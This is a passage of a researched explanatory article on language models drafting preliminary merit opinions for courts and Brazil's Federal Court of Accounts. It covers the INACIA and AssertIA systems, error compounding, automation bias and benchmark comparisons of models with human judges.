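# Language models' preliminary opinions on the merits of legal claims: reliability and influence on judges and auditors

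## What is a preliminary merit assessment, and why ask a language model for one?

A preliminary merit assessment is an opinion, given before the full decision, on whether a claim appears grounded in law and likely to succeed. Judges form one before they freeze a contract until a lawsuit ends. Court attorneys form one when they check whether an unanswered debt claim meets the statute's requirements, and public auditors form one when a losing bidder complains about a tender. Some of these institutions now get the first draft from a language model, an AI system that is trained on large amounts of text and generates text in reply to a prompt.

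Civil-law countries call the test *fumus boni iuris*, literally "smoke of good law". *INACIA* (Pereira, Assumpcao et al., 2024) defines it as apparent grounding in law and a reasonable chance of success at trial. The system described in the paper drafts preliminary merit opinions for Brazil's Federal Court of Accounts (TCU). A court of accounts is a public audit body with adjudicative powers. It examines how agencies spend public money, and it can suspend a tender, order its annulment or impose sanctions.

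### An invented complaint

An invented case makes the pieces easier to keep apart. A federal hospital in Brazil runs an electronic auction for a cleaning contract with an estimated value of R$12 million. A firm called Aurora wins with a bid of R$5.8 million. The runner-up, Boreal, appeals to the hospital on the ground that nobody could do the work at that price. The hospital agrees, disqualifies Aurora and turns to Boreal. Aurora then complains to the TCU, asks it to suspend the tender, and makes three allegations:

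- The low-bid allegation: the hospital never gave Aurora a chance to show that its price was workable.
- The ignored-reply allegation: the hospital decided Boreal's appeal without reading the written reply that Aurora had filed on time.
- The false-certificate allegation: Boreal's certificate of past experience is a forgery.

They are hard in different ways. Article 59 of the procurement law, Law 14.133/2021, provides that an agency *may* check whether a low bid is workable, so Aurora needs precedent to show that the hospital had to check. The file clearly shows that the reply was ignored, since it contains an upload receipt and a decision stating that no reply existed, but whether that omission invalidates the tender is an open question. The file contains no evidence about the certificate except Aurora's word, and legal reading can't supply what is missing.

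### Merits, admissibility, urgency and the final decision

The TCU has to decide whether to hear the complaint before anyone looks at its merits. Pereira and colleagues list five criteria for admissibility: a complainant with standing, a matter within the court's jurisdiction, enough evidence, a public interest, and clear writing. Aurora's complaint could meet all five criteria even if every allegation in it were wrong.

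The separate test for urgency, *periculum in mora*, is whether waiting for the full decision would cause harm. That depends mostly on timing, such as how soon the hospital will sign with Boreal, and very little on who is right. The final decision comes after the hospital has answered and can contradict the preliminary one.

In ruling 948/2024, the TCU (2024) settled a dispute in which these questions had different answers. A regional labour court in Minas Gerais had opened a tender worth about R$25.9 million for security guards. One bidder meant to offer R$22,705,000 but typed R$22,705. It blamed the bidding platform and complained that the labour court had ignored its replies to rivals' appeals. The TCU's auditors found the complaint admissible, saw no legal plausibility in the platform claim, noticed signs of other irregularities, and could not tell whether delay would do harm. They proposed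 hearing from the labour court first. The rapporteur, the minister in charge of the case, disagreed and suspended the tender because the labour court was already examining the next offer. The same firm had asked a federal judge for the same suspension on the same grounds, and the judge refused.

In May 2024 the TCU upheld the complaint in part and ordered the agency to annul the tender over the ignored replies, although the rapporteur thought that reading them would probably have changed nothing. The judge's earlier refusal may not mean that anyone misread the law, since such a refusal can rest on urgency alone. Still, competent people took different preliminary positions on much the same facts, which makes it difficult to score a language model against a single right answer.

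### Who reads the opinion, and what a mistake costs

Interim relief is a temporary order that keeps things as they are until the final decision. The judge or minister who must sign the order reads the merit assessment, sometimes before the other side has answered. *Do Periculum in Mora Inverso (Reverso)* (Friede, 2014) treats fumus boni iuris and periculum in mora as the two classic requirements. The TCU's internal rules put more emphasis on urgency. Article 276 allows a suspension on grounds of urgency, well-founded fear of serious harm to public funds or the public interest, or a risk that the merits decision will come too late to have any effect. It does not mention fumus boni iuris by name, though the auditors in the Minas Gerais case examined "legal plausibility" under its own heading.

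The TCU may give the agency up to five working days to respond before deciding whether to suspend the tender, or it may suspend the tender at once and hear the agency within fifteen days. In both cases, the legal review is meant to be brief. Guidance from TCM-PA (2023), the audit court for the municipalities of the state of Pará, describes interim measures as exceptional, provisional and based on decisions that do not examine the merits in depth. A court of accounts that suspends a tender then has 25 working days under the procurement law, extendable once, to rule on the merits.

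If the TCU wrongly suspends the hospital's tender, the hospital may go without cleaners. Brazilian lawyers call the harm that relief itself may cause "reverse danger". The rapporteur in the Minas Gerais case took it into account by checking that the old security contract still had months to run. If the TCU wrongly refuses to suspend the tender, the hospital signs with Boreal, and Aurora may win its case only after Boreal has started work.

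A court of accounts also screens complaints that contain no request for suspension. The auditor writes an *instruction* for the judging panel, which sets out the facts, the legal analysis and a proposed decision. Signs of irregularity can be enough to justify questioning the agency, as the auditors' proposal in Minas Gerais shows. An opinion that is too generous to the complainant wastes the agency's and the auditor's time, while one that is too harsh may lead to the complaint being closed as an unlawful tender continues at public expense.

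American courts do something similar with default judgments, which they give to the claimant when the defendant does not respond, after checking that the claim meets legal requirements. In Los Angeles, research attorneys do the checking and a judge decides. The court checks the claim against a list of requirements rather than forecasting who would win. When a company has bought up old debts and sues to collect them, California's Civil Code requires, among other things, a sworn declaration, evidence of the balance and a documented chain of ownership, and the company must have sued within four years of the last payment. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi et al., 2026) notes that defendants respond in only 6% of debt collection cases filed there, so there is usually nobody on the other side to point out a missing page. A wrong approval can lead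 to people losing their homes or wages in a case they never really took part in (Stanford University, 2026), while a wrong refusal typically delays the debt buyer, who has to amend the filing.

A tentative ruling is a draft decision that a judge prepares before hearing argument. It applies the same legal standard as the final ruling on the motion. Some courts publish the draft, which lets a party harmed by a mistake challenge it at the hearing, though that party must persuade the judge to change a position the judge has already written down. In some California courts, the draft becomes the order if nobody asks to be heard. This spares the winning side a hearing but makes an uncontested mistake binding on the losing side.

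### What a language model does with the file

A language model builds its answer one word or part of a word at a time, drawing each according to probabilities it learned in training. The same prompt can therefore yield different answers on different runs, as *JudgeGPT* (Ferrari, Narang and Chien, 2025) points out. This matters in court because Aurora's complaint, submitted twice, might be assessed once as grounded in law and once as inconclusive. The same process can also produce a hallucination, a false or invented statement presented as fact, such as a reference to a TCU ruling on low bids that does not exist.

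Developers try to limit this with retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search engine finds relevant passages in a document collection and the model writes its answer from them. *AI Assistance for Court Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026), an earlier version of the Los Angeles study, describes one such tool for case files of about 55 pages. The tool stores each file page by page, fetches the 4 or 10 pages that best match a given legal requirement, and passes them to the model. For Aurora's low-bid allegation, a similar tool would search the procurement law and past TCU rulings.

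Retrieval leaves plenty of room for error. A past ruling may closely resemble Aurora's complaint but be worthless because a later decision overruled it. *Tasks and Roles in Legal AI* (Koenecke, Stiglitz and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem. And if neither the file nor the databases contain anything about Boreal's certificate, more searching will not help.

### The model's mistakes and the reader's

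The model makes an error if it reports that the false-certificate allegation is well founded when the file has no evidence for it. An auditor who copies that conclusion into the instruction without noticing the missing evidence makes a different kind of error. Better search or a better model might prevent the bad opinion, but once the model has given it, only the auditor's own checking stops it from reaching the panel.

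Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking. Worledge and colleagues consider it most damaging when people accept a wrong recommendation on something they would have got right alone. Researchers can measure the result as an over-reliance rate, the share of wrong machine opinions that the human decision-maker accepts. Say that a model is wrong on 10 allegations out of 100 and the auditor accepts 4 of those 10. The over-reliance rate is 40%, and four bad opinions reach the panel. Now replace the model with one that is wrong only 5 times in 100, and suppose the auditor, impressed, stops checking. All five get through. The better model has left the panel slightly worse off. (The auditor can also err in the other direction, by rejecting opinions that were correct.)

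Anchoring is the influence of a first figure or opinion on a later judgment. Even without a language model, an auditor's instruction can anchor the minister who reads it, and a tentative ruling can anchor the judge who wrote it. So it is often fairer to compare a model's opinion with a colleague's opinion than with the judgment of someone who comes to the file with no prior view.

An auditor with limited time wants to know which of the model's opinions to distrust. The model's stated confidence could help if it is well calibrated, meaning that it matches the share of opinions that prove correct. For example, about 80% of the opinions given with 80% confidence should be correct. A model is overconfident when it states or implies a higher chance of being right than its record supports. Legal prose written in an assured tone can imply this without giving a number.

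Persuadability is how much a model's decision changes with the quality of the advocacy when the case stays the same. If Aurora hires a better lawyer to rewrite its complaint using the same facts and documents, the model's opinion should not change much.

### The case for asking a model, and the worry

The first argument for using models is the number of cases courts handle. Brazil had about 83.8 million active proceedings in 2023, according to Ferrari and colleagues, one of whom is a Brazilian federal judge. The average judge there closes more than 2,000 cases a year, or about 8.6 final rulings per working day. That leaves less than an hour for each in an eight-hour day, even before time spent on procedural rulings. The Los Angeles Superior Court sends as many as 30,000 default judgment requests in debt cases to its staff for review each year. Worledge and colleagues estimate that research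 attorneys spend four minutes on each request, or less than twenty seconds for each of the more than a dozen requirements they must verify.

At that speed people miss things. Worledge and colleagues audited 188 cases in which the court had granted default judgment. They found that 4% had defects that should have prevented judgment, 10% should have ended in a smaller award, and 32% needed an amended filing first. The 4% amounts to seven or eight cases, so the true rate could plausibly be half that or double. The law students who did the coding also took about 14 minutes a case, so the audit partly measures what reviewers would catch with ten more minutes. The best argument for asking a language model is that the court does not have those ten minutes, so the alternative is a hurried human review whose mistakes mostly go unnoticed. LAist reported that the same court has been testing an AI clerk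 for its judges since February 2026.

The main worry is that judges and auditors may accept a fluent first opinion before they have thought about the claim themselves. Koenecke and colleagues separate legal tasks, such as research and drafting, from legal judgments, such as who is liable. They associate judges' use of language models for tasks with over-reliance and loss of skill, and their use for judgments with damage to deliberation. A preliminary merit assessment belongs to both categories, because it is a draft that contains a judgment.

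Language models can now produce fluent legal argument. *An AI Playground for the Courts* (Ho and Martin, 2026) describes a test by the appellate lawyer Adam Unikowsky, who gave a 2025 model the briefs from a case he had argued before the US Supreme Court and had it answer the justices' actual questions. The model sometimes missed the point of a question, but he concluded that it would make an above-average advocate there. Skill at advocacy is worrying in a model that is supposed to give a neutral opinion.

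The file in Aurora's case contains nothing about Boreal's certificate. An auditor starting from a blank page has to ask what the file says about the certificate and so discovers the gap, whereas one starting from a tidy paragraph that calls the allegation well founded has to notice that something is missing. The Daily Journal's *Can AI reduce the work it creates* calls for any first-pass tool to show what it reviewed, what rule it applied, and why it flagged an issue or failed to. Failures to flag are harder to check because they leave nothing on the page.

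Using a language model could also save money. Pereira and colleagues estimate that a TCU case takes about 30 hours and $1,750 of human work before it reaches the panel, against under 20 minutes and $10 for their system, before human review of its draft. An auditor who rereads the whole file to check that draft loses much of the saving. They calculate that a 1% cut in human time, or 18 minutes a case, would cover the system's cost, so the court could afford thorough checking. It is less certain that a court with some 2,000 such cases a year would spend the hours on it.

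## How does a system turn a complaint into an opinion on its merits?

The $10 estimate belongs to INACIA, a system that two Brazilian companies built with university researchers and TCU staff to draft auditors' instructions. In its 2021 specification for the project, before most people had heard of language models, the TCU asked for software that would read a complaint, estimate the chance of interim relief and draft the instruction. A sample dashboard shows a made-up complaint with a 78% chance of interim relief, a 75% chance of success and a recommendation to suspend the tender without hearing the agency first.

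*INA2* (2022), the winning bid from NeuralMind and Terranova Consultoria, offered to train a model similar to OpenAI's GPT-3 for about R$6.2 million, and the TCU would own the model. The prototype that Pereira and colleagues described in early 2024 instead used commercial models, including OpenAI's GPT-4. It could turn a complaint into a finished draft without human intervention.

### From a pile of files to a list of allegations

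Complainants can write to the TCU in almost any form and attach anything, from invoices to photographs. INACIA first runs each file through Apache Tika, a program that extracts text from documents. If Tika finds no readable characters, INACIA sends the file to a Microsoft service that recognises text in images. This should work for a photograph of Aurora's upload receipt, but it may not for an old scan with a garbled layer of text behind the image, because Tika would find characters there and INACIA would not send the file on. The TCU had warned bidders that its scanned filings were full of recognition errors.

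The model then fills in a form with basic facts, such as the complainant's name, the agency and the value of the contract. It starts with the first two pages of the complaint. If any facts are still missing, the system searches the attachments by keyword, using queries the developers wrote in advance.

GPT-4 next lists the allegations and requests. It receives the whole complaint, an example of a good list, and instructions to number the items in order of appearance. For Aurora, it should return the allegations about the low bid, the ignored reply and the false certificate, plus the request to suspend the tender.

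The later analysis of the merits works from this list. Suppose Aurora's lawyer mentions the ignored reply only briefly, in a long passage about price. The model might treat it as part of the low-bid allegation. INACIA would then never examine the best-supported allegation, and the draft would still look complete.

### Admissibility and urgency

To assess admissibility, the model checks the TCU's five criteria one at a time. It writes search queries and can look in the case file and the court's past rulings, statute collection and internal rules. The search engine finds documents that contain the words of the query, then ranks them by relevance with a neural network tuned for Brazilian Portuguese. The model reads the results, writes a paragraph of reasoning and answers yes or no.

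If the model finds nothing to confirm that a complainant has standing, it concludes that the complainant lacks standing. A bad search can therefore produce the same answer as a real defect in the complaint.

Pereira and colleagues print one of these paragraphs, about a 2021 auction held by Brazil's environmental agency. According to the paragraph, the allegations, if true, could point to a loss of public money, restricted competition, poor performance of the contract, fraud and ineffective public policy. At this stage, TCU auditors ask whether the case would matter to the public if the complainant proved it. The paragraph answers that question, but it would fit nearly any complaint about a tender.

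INACIA assesses urgency differently. It first searches the file for the phrase "draft contract" and sets drafts aside, since they are easily mistaken for signed contracts. It then applies two rules. There is no danger in delay if the agency has already signed the contract, because the TCU can no longer stop it from taking effect, or if the contract has already been delayed, cancelled or blocked.

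The model first determines whether there is a signed contract and whether anything has delayed it. Ordinary program code, not the model, turns those answers into "accepted" or "rejected". The model then receives the result and writes the paragraph explaining it.

Aurora should get "accepted", since the hospital has not signed with Boreal and nothing has halted the tender. But the file might contain the hospital's current cleaning contract with another firm. If the model mistakes that for the new contract, the code will correctly apply the rule to a wrong fact, and the model will write a fluent paragraph explaining why there is no urgency. An auditor can find this kind of mistake quickly because INACIA records which documents it relied on.

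INACIA's two urgency rules are also rather crude. In the specification, the TCU listed questions that auditors ask about reverse danger, such as whether the service is essential and whether an existing contract covers it. The rules include neither question, and they have no way to return "can't tell", which is roughly what the auditors concluded in the Minas Gerais security case.

### The merits

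The preliminary merit assessment has two stages. In the first, the model labels each allegation on its list as grounded in law, not grounded in law, or inconclusive. It uses a method called ReAct, which alternates between reasoning and searching. The model plans what to look for, runs a search, reads the results and decides what to do next.

The label for the low-bid allegation depends on the model's search as much as on its legal reasoning. The model might look up article 59, read that an agency *may* check whether a low price is workable, and then search for past rulings in which the TCU treated that check as a duty. If it finds one, "grounded" is a reasonable label. Otherwise, "inconclusive" or "not grounded" would be just as reasonable.

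To assess the allegation that a reply was ignored, the model must read the upload receipt together with the hospital's decision. "Grounded" is then the natural answer.

The false-certificate allegation shows a problem with the labels. Forging a certificate is illegal, so the allegation is "grounded in law" in the sense that the law would support Aurora if the facts were true. But Aurora lacks evidence. An auditor would want "inconclusive" here, but a model that takes the label literally could answer "grounded" without getting the law wrong. Pereira and colleagues do not say how the three labels should distinguish a weak legal argument from a missing fact.

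In the second stage, the model receives the allegations with their labels, writes a paragraph of reasons, and then picks one label for the whole case. The paragraph of reasons goes into the draft instruction.

No program code combines the labels on individual allegations into an opinion on the whole case. Suppose Aurora's three allegations are labelled inconclusive, grounded and inconclusive. One grounded allegation can be enough for the whole case to succeed, as in the Minas Gerais case, where the TCU annulled the tender over the ignored replies alone. A programmer could write that as a one-line rule, but it would give the wrong result when the only proven irregularity was trivial, such as a missing signature, which doesn't justify suspending a R$12 million tender.

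Leaving the merits to the model makes some sense, because two fixed rules can't judge how serious each defect is. But the same three labels might produce different results on different runs, and an auditor who disagrees has no rule to inspect. Central questions in a merits assessment include whether statute or past rulings, newer or older law, and one allegation or all of them take precedence, and Pereira and colleagues concede that the system contains little knowledge about them.

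The TCU had also asked for a degree of confidence with each recommendation on interim relief, and for a warning when missing information hindered a recommendation. The label "inconclusive" partly serves as that warning, but INACIA's merits step produces a label and a paragraph without a confidence percentage.

Finally, the model combines the pieces into recommendations for the judging panel, following examples by experienced auditors. The draft comes in separate sections so that an auditor can correct one without rerunning the others. This is convenient when a tax number is wrong but risky when a merits label is wrong, because if an auditor changes the label on the low-bid allegation, the model's case-level paragraph is still based on the old label.

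### How errors compound

Aurora's complaint gets at least six labels along the way: one for admissibility, one for urgency, one for each of its three allegations, and one for the merits of the whole case. Suppose that each label is right 90% of the time and that the errors are independent. The chance that all six are right is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.53

So nearly half of all drafts would contain at least one wrong label. If the five admissibility criteria count separately, there are ten labels, and only 35% of drafts would have every label right. For 90% of drafts to have all six labels right, each label would have to be right about 98.3% of the time.

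The TCU warns in its specification that an error in one phase spreads to later phases and multiplies with their errors. It gives this as a reason for buying the whole system from one supplier.

Real errors are not independent, though. One unreadable scan can spoil several labels in the same case, which concentrates the errors in fewer drafts. With six labels that are each 90% accurate, the share of drafts without any error could range from 40%, if no two errors fall in the same draft, to 90%, if all six labels are always wrong together. Some errors are also harmless. If the model labels the false-certificate allegation "not grounded" instead of "inconclusive", the label for the whole case may well stay the same.

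The 90% is only an assumption, since Pereira and colleagues published no accuracy figures for the individual labels.

### What the evaluation measured

The researchers tested INACIA as a whole on 122 closed cases from 2019 to 2022. All concerned alleged violations of one procurement law, and in all of them the auditor had analysed urgency. The researchers scored only the final recommendations. Their reference data included a merits entry for every case, so they could have checked INACIA's merits label against it, but the paper doesn't report that comparison. The evaluation therefore doesn't show how often INACIA's opinion on the merits was right.

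GPT-4 did most of the marking. It extracted 33 pieces of information per case from the auditors' original instructions, which became the reference data. A senior researcher checked 30 of the cases and found no errors. That is reassuring, but a sample of 30 can't rule out errors in nearly 10% of all cases.

GPT-4 then turned each auditor's recommendations into a checklist and looked for every item in INACIA's draft. It also did the reverse, drawing up a checklist from INACIA's draft and looking for the items in the auditor's text. The one checklist printed in the paper has five items:

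- checking admissibility
- considering whether to join the case to a related one
- deciding on the refusal of interim relief
- notifying the complainant
- considering whether to close the file

Of the five items, only the one on interim relief has much to do with the merits, so a draft could get that item wrong and still match the auditor on the other four.

The average scores were 0.592 for precision, 0.401 for recall and 0.429 for F1, which combines the two. In normal usage, recall would be the share of the auditor's points that appear in INACIA's draft, and precision the share of the draft's points that appear in the auditor's text. If the auditor's text contains ten points, INACIA's draft contains five, and four appear in both, recall is 40% and precision is 80%.

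The paper does not follow this consistently. Its methods section describes precision as the agreement of INACIA's draft with the auditor's text, and its worked example counts how many of the auditor's points the draft contains, which is usually called recall. The results section then describes both numbers as the share of the auditor's points found in the draft, but they can't both be that share, because one is 59.2% and the other is 40.1%. Either INACIA covered about 59% of what the auditors recommended and about 40% of its own points matched theirs, or the other way round. The F1 score of 0.429 is the same in both cases, because F1 gives the two numbers equal weight.

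The averages hide a wide spread. The best draft reached an F1 of 0.933 and the worst scored zero.

Two checks help show how far GPT-4 can be trusted as a marker. Pereira and colleagues had an auditor look at five examples with scores below 0.3 or above 0.7, and the auditor agreed that the low-scoring ones were inconsistent with the original text and the high-scoring ones consistent. The average score lies between 0.3 and 0.7, where nobody checked. On a public collection of summaries, the method's consistency scores had a correlation of about 0.6 with human ratings, which was better than two rival methods but far from perfect. The reported scores may overstate the real agreement between the two texts if GPT-4 is lenient towards text from a model like itself, or understate it if GPT-4 misses points that the texts express in different words.

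Disagreement with an auditor isn't always a mistake, either. In the Minas Gerais case, a draft that recommended suspension would have agreed with the minister but lost marks in this evaluation because it differed from the auditor.

The scores come from a prototype built on GPT-4 in 2023, and current models are much stronger. A stronger model would probably read the file better and search more sensibly, but someone would still have to specify what "grounded in law" means when there is no evidence.

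### What the cost comparison leaves out

The comparison of $10 with $1,750 a case covers the cost of producing a draft, but not the cost of a wrong one.

Suppose Boreal's price is R$1 million higher than Aurora's, or about $200,000 at five reais to the dollar. If a wrong merits label leads the TCU to close Aurora's complaint instead of upholding it, the public could pay that difference. Now suppose the system saves a fifth of the auditors' time, worth $350 a case, or $700,000 a year over 2,000 cases. Four additional mistakes of this size per year would cost more than the system saves.

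*AssertIA*, an article by Mitchell, Leite and other TCU staff involved in the project, reports that the TCU's planners estimated the benefits of the same 20% cut in time at R$10 million a year. That is nearly three times as much, perhaps because the planners counted more kinds of cases. By their estimate, ten such mistakes would cancel the benefit.

Auditors working alone also close good complaints, so only the *additional* mistakes made with the system matter. The system might prevent some mistakes by finding a ruling that a tired auditor would have missed. Without error rates for auditors with and without the system, nobody can say whether including this missing item in the calculation would count for or against the system.

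### From INACIA to AssertIA

The TCU never put the automatic pipeline into regular use. Its contract had exit points, and the first six months were a trial in which the prototype had to write instructions without human help. According to Mitchell and colleagues, the prototype matched the human instruction in up to 40% of cases, but they don't explain what counts as a match. This figure doesn't confirm the similar recall of 0.401 in the earlier paper, which measured a share of points, not a share of cases.

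The court concluded that the technology was feasible but that an auditor had to work with it interactively. It discarded the prototype and continued the project under a new name, AssertIA, which has been available to auditors as a pilot since March 2025.

AssertIA consists of virtual rooms for different kinds of work. In the room for complaints, the auditor talks to a team of software agents, each with its own instructions and tools. One extracts the allegations, another drafts the section on legal plausibility, and another deals with urgency. The agents can open only the documents that the auditor has authorised. They prepare a briefing with the alleged irregularities, the defence's arguments, the relevant law and a timeline, and they include links to specific pages of the case file. An auditor who opens these links can check claims about the file more easily.

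The larger change is that the auditor now reaches the conclusion. INACIA gave the auditor an opinion with reasons, whereas AssertIA supplies reasons for an opinion the auditor has stated. In Mitchell and colleagues' example, an auditor writes that it is unreasonable to require bidders to own an asphalt plant, and asks the drafting agent to argue the point from the documents and the purpose of the tender. After observing users, Mitchell and colleagues came to think that a good system should make auditors write down their own conclusion at every step.

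For Aurora's false-certificate allegation, this restores some of the advantage of starting from a blank page. But the drafting agent will argue for whatever the auditor believes. An auditor who wrongly thinks that article 59 always requires a check will get a well-written argument with references, and may become more certain. The briefing can also shape the auditor's view before the auditor writes anything. The article doesn't report an experiment on whether machine opinions sway auditors in practice.

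A planned feature might help with the one-sided arguments. Two agents would use precedents to argue opposite sides of an allegation before the auditor decides. This suits the low-bid allegation well, because "may" has two plausible readings and past rulings could support either. It would do little for the false-certificate allegation, where both agents would be arguing about a document nobody has examined.

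Mitchell and colleagues report time savings of more than 20% on most of the tasks they tested. Several users also said that they had more time to think about their decisions because they spent less effort on routine work. That would be a benefit, and critics of such tools expect the opposite. But the article doesn't give the number of users or tasks, describe a comparison group, or report whether the instructions got better or worse. The saving on a whole case may also be less than 20%, since an auditor may spend most of the case on other tasks. And some of the people reporting the savings planned the project, whose economic justification was a 20% saving.

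The contract provided for further development until October 2026. In April 2026 the TCU presented AssertIA at a national meeting of courts of accounts. Jornal Panorama Minas reported that the court described it as a tool that reads documents, identifies legal grounds and searches for precedents to support the auditor's decision. The court later announced a forum on AI in public administration for 12 November 2026. Jornal Plateia's *TCU reúne três poderes em Brasília para definir as regras e limites* (2026) reported plans for the first demonstrations of new TCU tools and the signing of a charter on integrity and transparency, but did not name AssertIA. It is unclear whether the system has moved beyond the pilot.

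TCU staff also have a general assistant called ChatTCU. The court launched it in March 2023 as a simple chatbot on GPT-3.5, with no guarantee of confidentiality, and moved it to a protected cloud service four months later. According to the TCU, it now answers questions about selected case law and internal rules by retrieving passages, which it shows with the answer. The court sets the model's randomness to zero to make answers more precise, but users have been able to change this setting since May 2025.

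The May 2025 version also includes an agent that drafts votes on appeals for reconsideration, using case documents that the user selects. A vote is the minister's proposed decision, which comes after the auditor's instruction. If an auditor uses AssertIA for the instruction and a minister's office uses ChatTCU for the vote, similar models may have drafted both. The minister's office would then be a weaker check on the auditor than the court's procedure assumes.

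### Other courts of accounts

Most of Brazil's 33 courts of accounts seem to use AI. For *Inteligência Artificial em Tribunais de Contas*, Rodrigues, Machado and colleagues sent all 33 a questionnaire and got usable answers from 24, with data from 2024. Twenty of the 24 used AI, and 18 used software that processes language. Nineteen developed their own tools, 14 bought tools, and many did both.

These numbers don't show how many courts let a model assess the merits of a complaint. The questions were yes-or-no, so a court that uses a language tool to sort incoming mail counts the same as one that uses it to draft legal opinions. The nine courts without usable answers also include some with relevant projects. Pernambuco's court, for example, has a platform that organises case information and suggests how to structure a vote, according to Jornal Panorama Minas.

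In the survey, only three courts had ethical standards for using AI in audits, while 15 used AI without having any. The TCU reported having none. Eight of the 23 courts that answered the questions on training had not supported training in the use of AI, and five of those eight were already using it. Rodrigues and colleagues worry that untrained staff may be poorly equipped to deal with automated decisions. That concern seems fair, because the safeguard in nearly all these systems is a member of staff who reads the output.

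Leite (2026), in *Tribunal de Contas lança IA Seixas com banco de prompts*, reported that Paraíba's court has since launched an assistant that finds information in a case, summarises documents and connects data from different filings. According to the headline, the assistant does not replace technical analysis. In São Paulo, Sarquis and Galindo (2026) proposed a system that combines a language model with retrieval to support decisions in public employees' pension cases. Pension cases may be easier to start with because they probably follow a more regular pattern than complaints about tenders.

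Some of the new tools produce text that later searches could find. The Federal District's court uses one to write headnotes, the short statements of a ruling's legal point that lawyers often read first. The offices of the court's members review them. In July 2026 the TCU added AI summaries to a public search covering about seven million documents (Grupo JML, 2026). The summaries don't cover selected case law and other material that already has an official summary. If a generated summary misstates a ruling on low bids, the next complainant may cite the ruling for something it never decided, and a model that retrieves the summary instead of the ruling may repeat the error.

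## How often are model-written legal assessments right?

Pereira and colleagues did not report how often INACIA's opinion on the merits was right, so the best available evidence comes from tests of language models on other legal questions. The results range from a perfect score to a clear fail, and much of the variation depends on what the researchers counted as right.

Suppose a model says Aurora's low-bid allegation is grounded in law. Researchers might check whether the TCU eventually upheld the allegation, or ask experienced auditors to mark the model's reasoning. They might also reword the law so that it has only one answer, for example by replacing "may" with "must" in article 59, and check whether the model gives that answer. A model could predict the TCU's decision by luck, with bad reasoning, or write a good opinion that the minister rejects. It could also apply "must" perfectly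 but be little help with the real article, which says "may".

### Applying a known rule

Models do best when researchers fix the correct answer in advance. In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5 a case that Klerman and Spamann had put to 61 US federal judges. A woman is severely injured in a car driven by her friend, and a court values her pain, scarring and loss of enjoyment of life at $750,000. The judge has to decide whether to apply Kansas law, which would limit that award to $250,000, or Nebraska law, which would allow all of it.

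In some versions the court sits in Wyoming, whose simple rule is to apply the law of the place where the accident happened. In others it sits in South Dakota, where a more open standard tells the judge to use the law of whichever state is most closely connected with the dispute. Klerman and Spamann took this to mean the state where both people lived. They also varied where the accident happened and which party deserved more sympathy, making eight versions in all.

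GPT-5 received the same briefs, statutes and precedents as the judges and answered each version 25 times. It chose the legally correct state in all 200 runs, while the judges did so in 52% of cases.

That comparison overstates the model's advantage. Of the 48 judges given a South Dakota version, 22 (46%) gave the expected answer, compared with 10 of the 13 (77%) given the Wyoming rule. Posner and Saran doubt that the judges given a South Dakota version made mistakes, because the standard allows a judge to give weight to the place of the injury and other contacts. The judges also had only 50 minutes and no clerks. The 200 runs are repeated answers to eight versions of a single dispute, so they measure GPT-5's consistency much better than its accuracy on other legal questions.

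GPT-4.1, an older model, chose the law of the shared home state every time, so it was right in every South Dakota run and wrong in every Wyoming run. Judged on the South Dakota runs alone, it would have looked flawless. Among the other models, Gemini 3 Pro followed the law in 100% of runs, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 92%, GPT-4o in 90%, o4-mini in 79%, Llama 4 Maverick in 75% and Llama 4 Scout in 50%.

GPT-4o's mistakes resembled those of judges. Of its 21 opinions that wrongly chose Nebraska law in South Dakota, 12 used where the parties lived after the accident instead of where they lived at the time. Nine of the 17 judges who wrongly chose Nebraska law did the same.

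In an earlier experiment, Posner and Saran (2026, *Judge AI*) had GPT-4o decide an appeal by a military commander convicted of aiding war crimes. Spamann and Klöhn had previously given the same case to 31 federal judges, varying whether the defendant was remorseful and whether an earlier ruling supported the conviction. The judges were swayed by the defendant's character but not by the precedent, while GPT-4o was swayed only by the precedent.

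GPT-4o upheld the conviction in 49 of 50 runs when the precedent supported it, but also in about three-quarters of runs when the precedent pointed towards reversal. Posner and Saran suspect the model is biased towards affirming. Upholding the conviction wasn't strictly an error, because the precedent was persuasive, not binding. But a model that agrees with the lower court most of the time is of limited use for finding that court's mistakes.

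GPT-4o also worked from summaries of the precedent and the trial judgment, because the judgment alone was about 164,000 words long. Posner and Saran think the summaries may have removed subtle cues about the defendant. They ran eight set-ups of newer models on the full documents. The defendant's character affected the decisions in four of them, though one of the four upheld the sympathetic defendant's conviction more often.

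### Is strict rule-following good judging?

Law students in the war crimes experiment had also followed precedent and ignored sympathy, as GPT-4o did. Posner and Saran count this resemblance against GPT-4o. They argue that a model that decides like a student is a worse judge than a professional, unless students are better judges than professionals. Their argument draws on legal realism, the view that judges do and sometimes should depart from the rules to avoid unjust or absurd results.

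The car accident case may be an example. Nebraska law was the expected answer for 54% of the judges, but 69% chose it, perhaps because they thought it unfair to cap a badly injured woman's compensation. The sample is too small to be sure. GPT-5 applied the cap whenever the law required it.

Formalists reply that judges who bend rules are making law, which is not their job. Posner and Saran discuss a 2018 study of bail in New York by Kleinberg and colleagues. State law requires judges to consider only the risk that a defendant will flee. A statistical model predicted that risk better than the judges did, and using it could have cut jailing by 41.9% without any increase in crime. This was partly because many judges considered factors the law excluded. The comparison with students is also weaker than it looks, because students, though inexperienced, aren't obviously wrong to ignore a war criminal's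 legally irrelevant apology.

The realist objection matters less for a preliminary merit assessment than for a final judgment, because a person still decides. If the draft accurately states what the rule requires, the auditor can depart from it openly and give reasons. The objection is stronger where the law grants discretion. A model that treated the "may" in article 59 as a firm duty, or as permission to ignore the question, would apply the law rigidly and incorrectly.

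### Satisfying an examiner

Poland's National Appeal Chamber decides disputes over public tenders, so its entrance exam is closer to Aurora's complaint than a car accident case is. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) gave three models the 2025 exam, which has a 50-question test of legal knowledge and a practical part in which candidates write a judgment on an appeal. The models could search statutes, commentary and past rulings, while the human candidates relied on memory. The official jury marked the judgments out of 100, and the pass mark was 50. Karp and colleagues then had GPT-4o mark the same judgments against the same criteria.

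| Model | Knowledge test | Judgment, marked by the jury | Judgment, marked by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 74% | 37 | 88 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 40% | 30 | 90 |
| Bielik 2.6 | 70% | 8 | 85 |

Claude's 40% is partly due to limits on how fast the researchers could query it. It answered only 30 questions in the time allowed and got 20 of them right.

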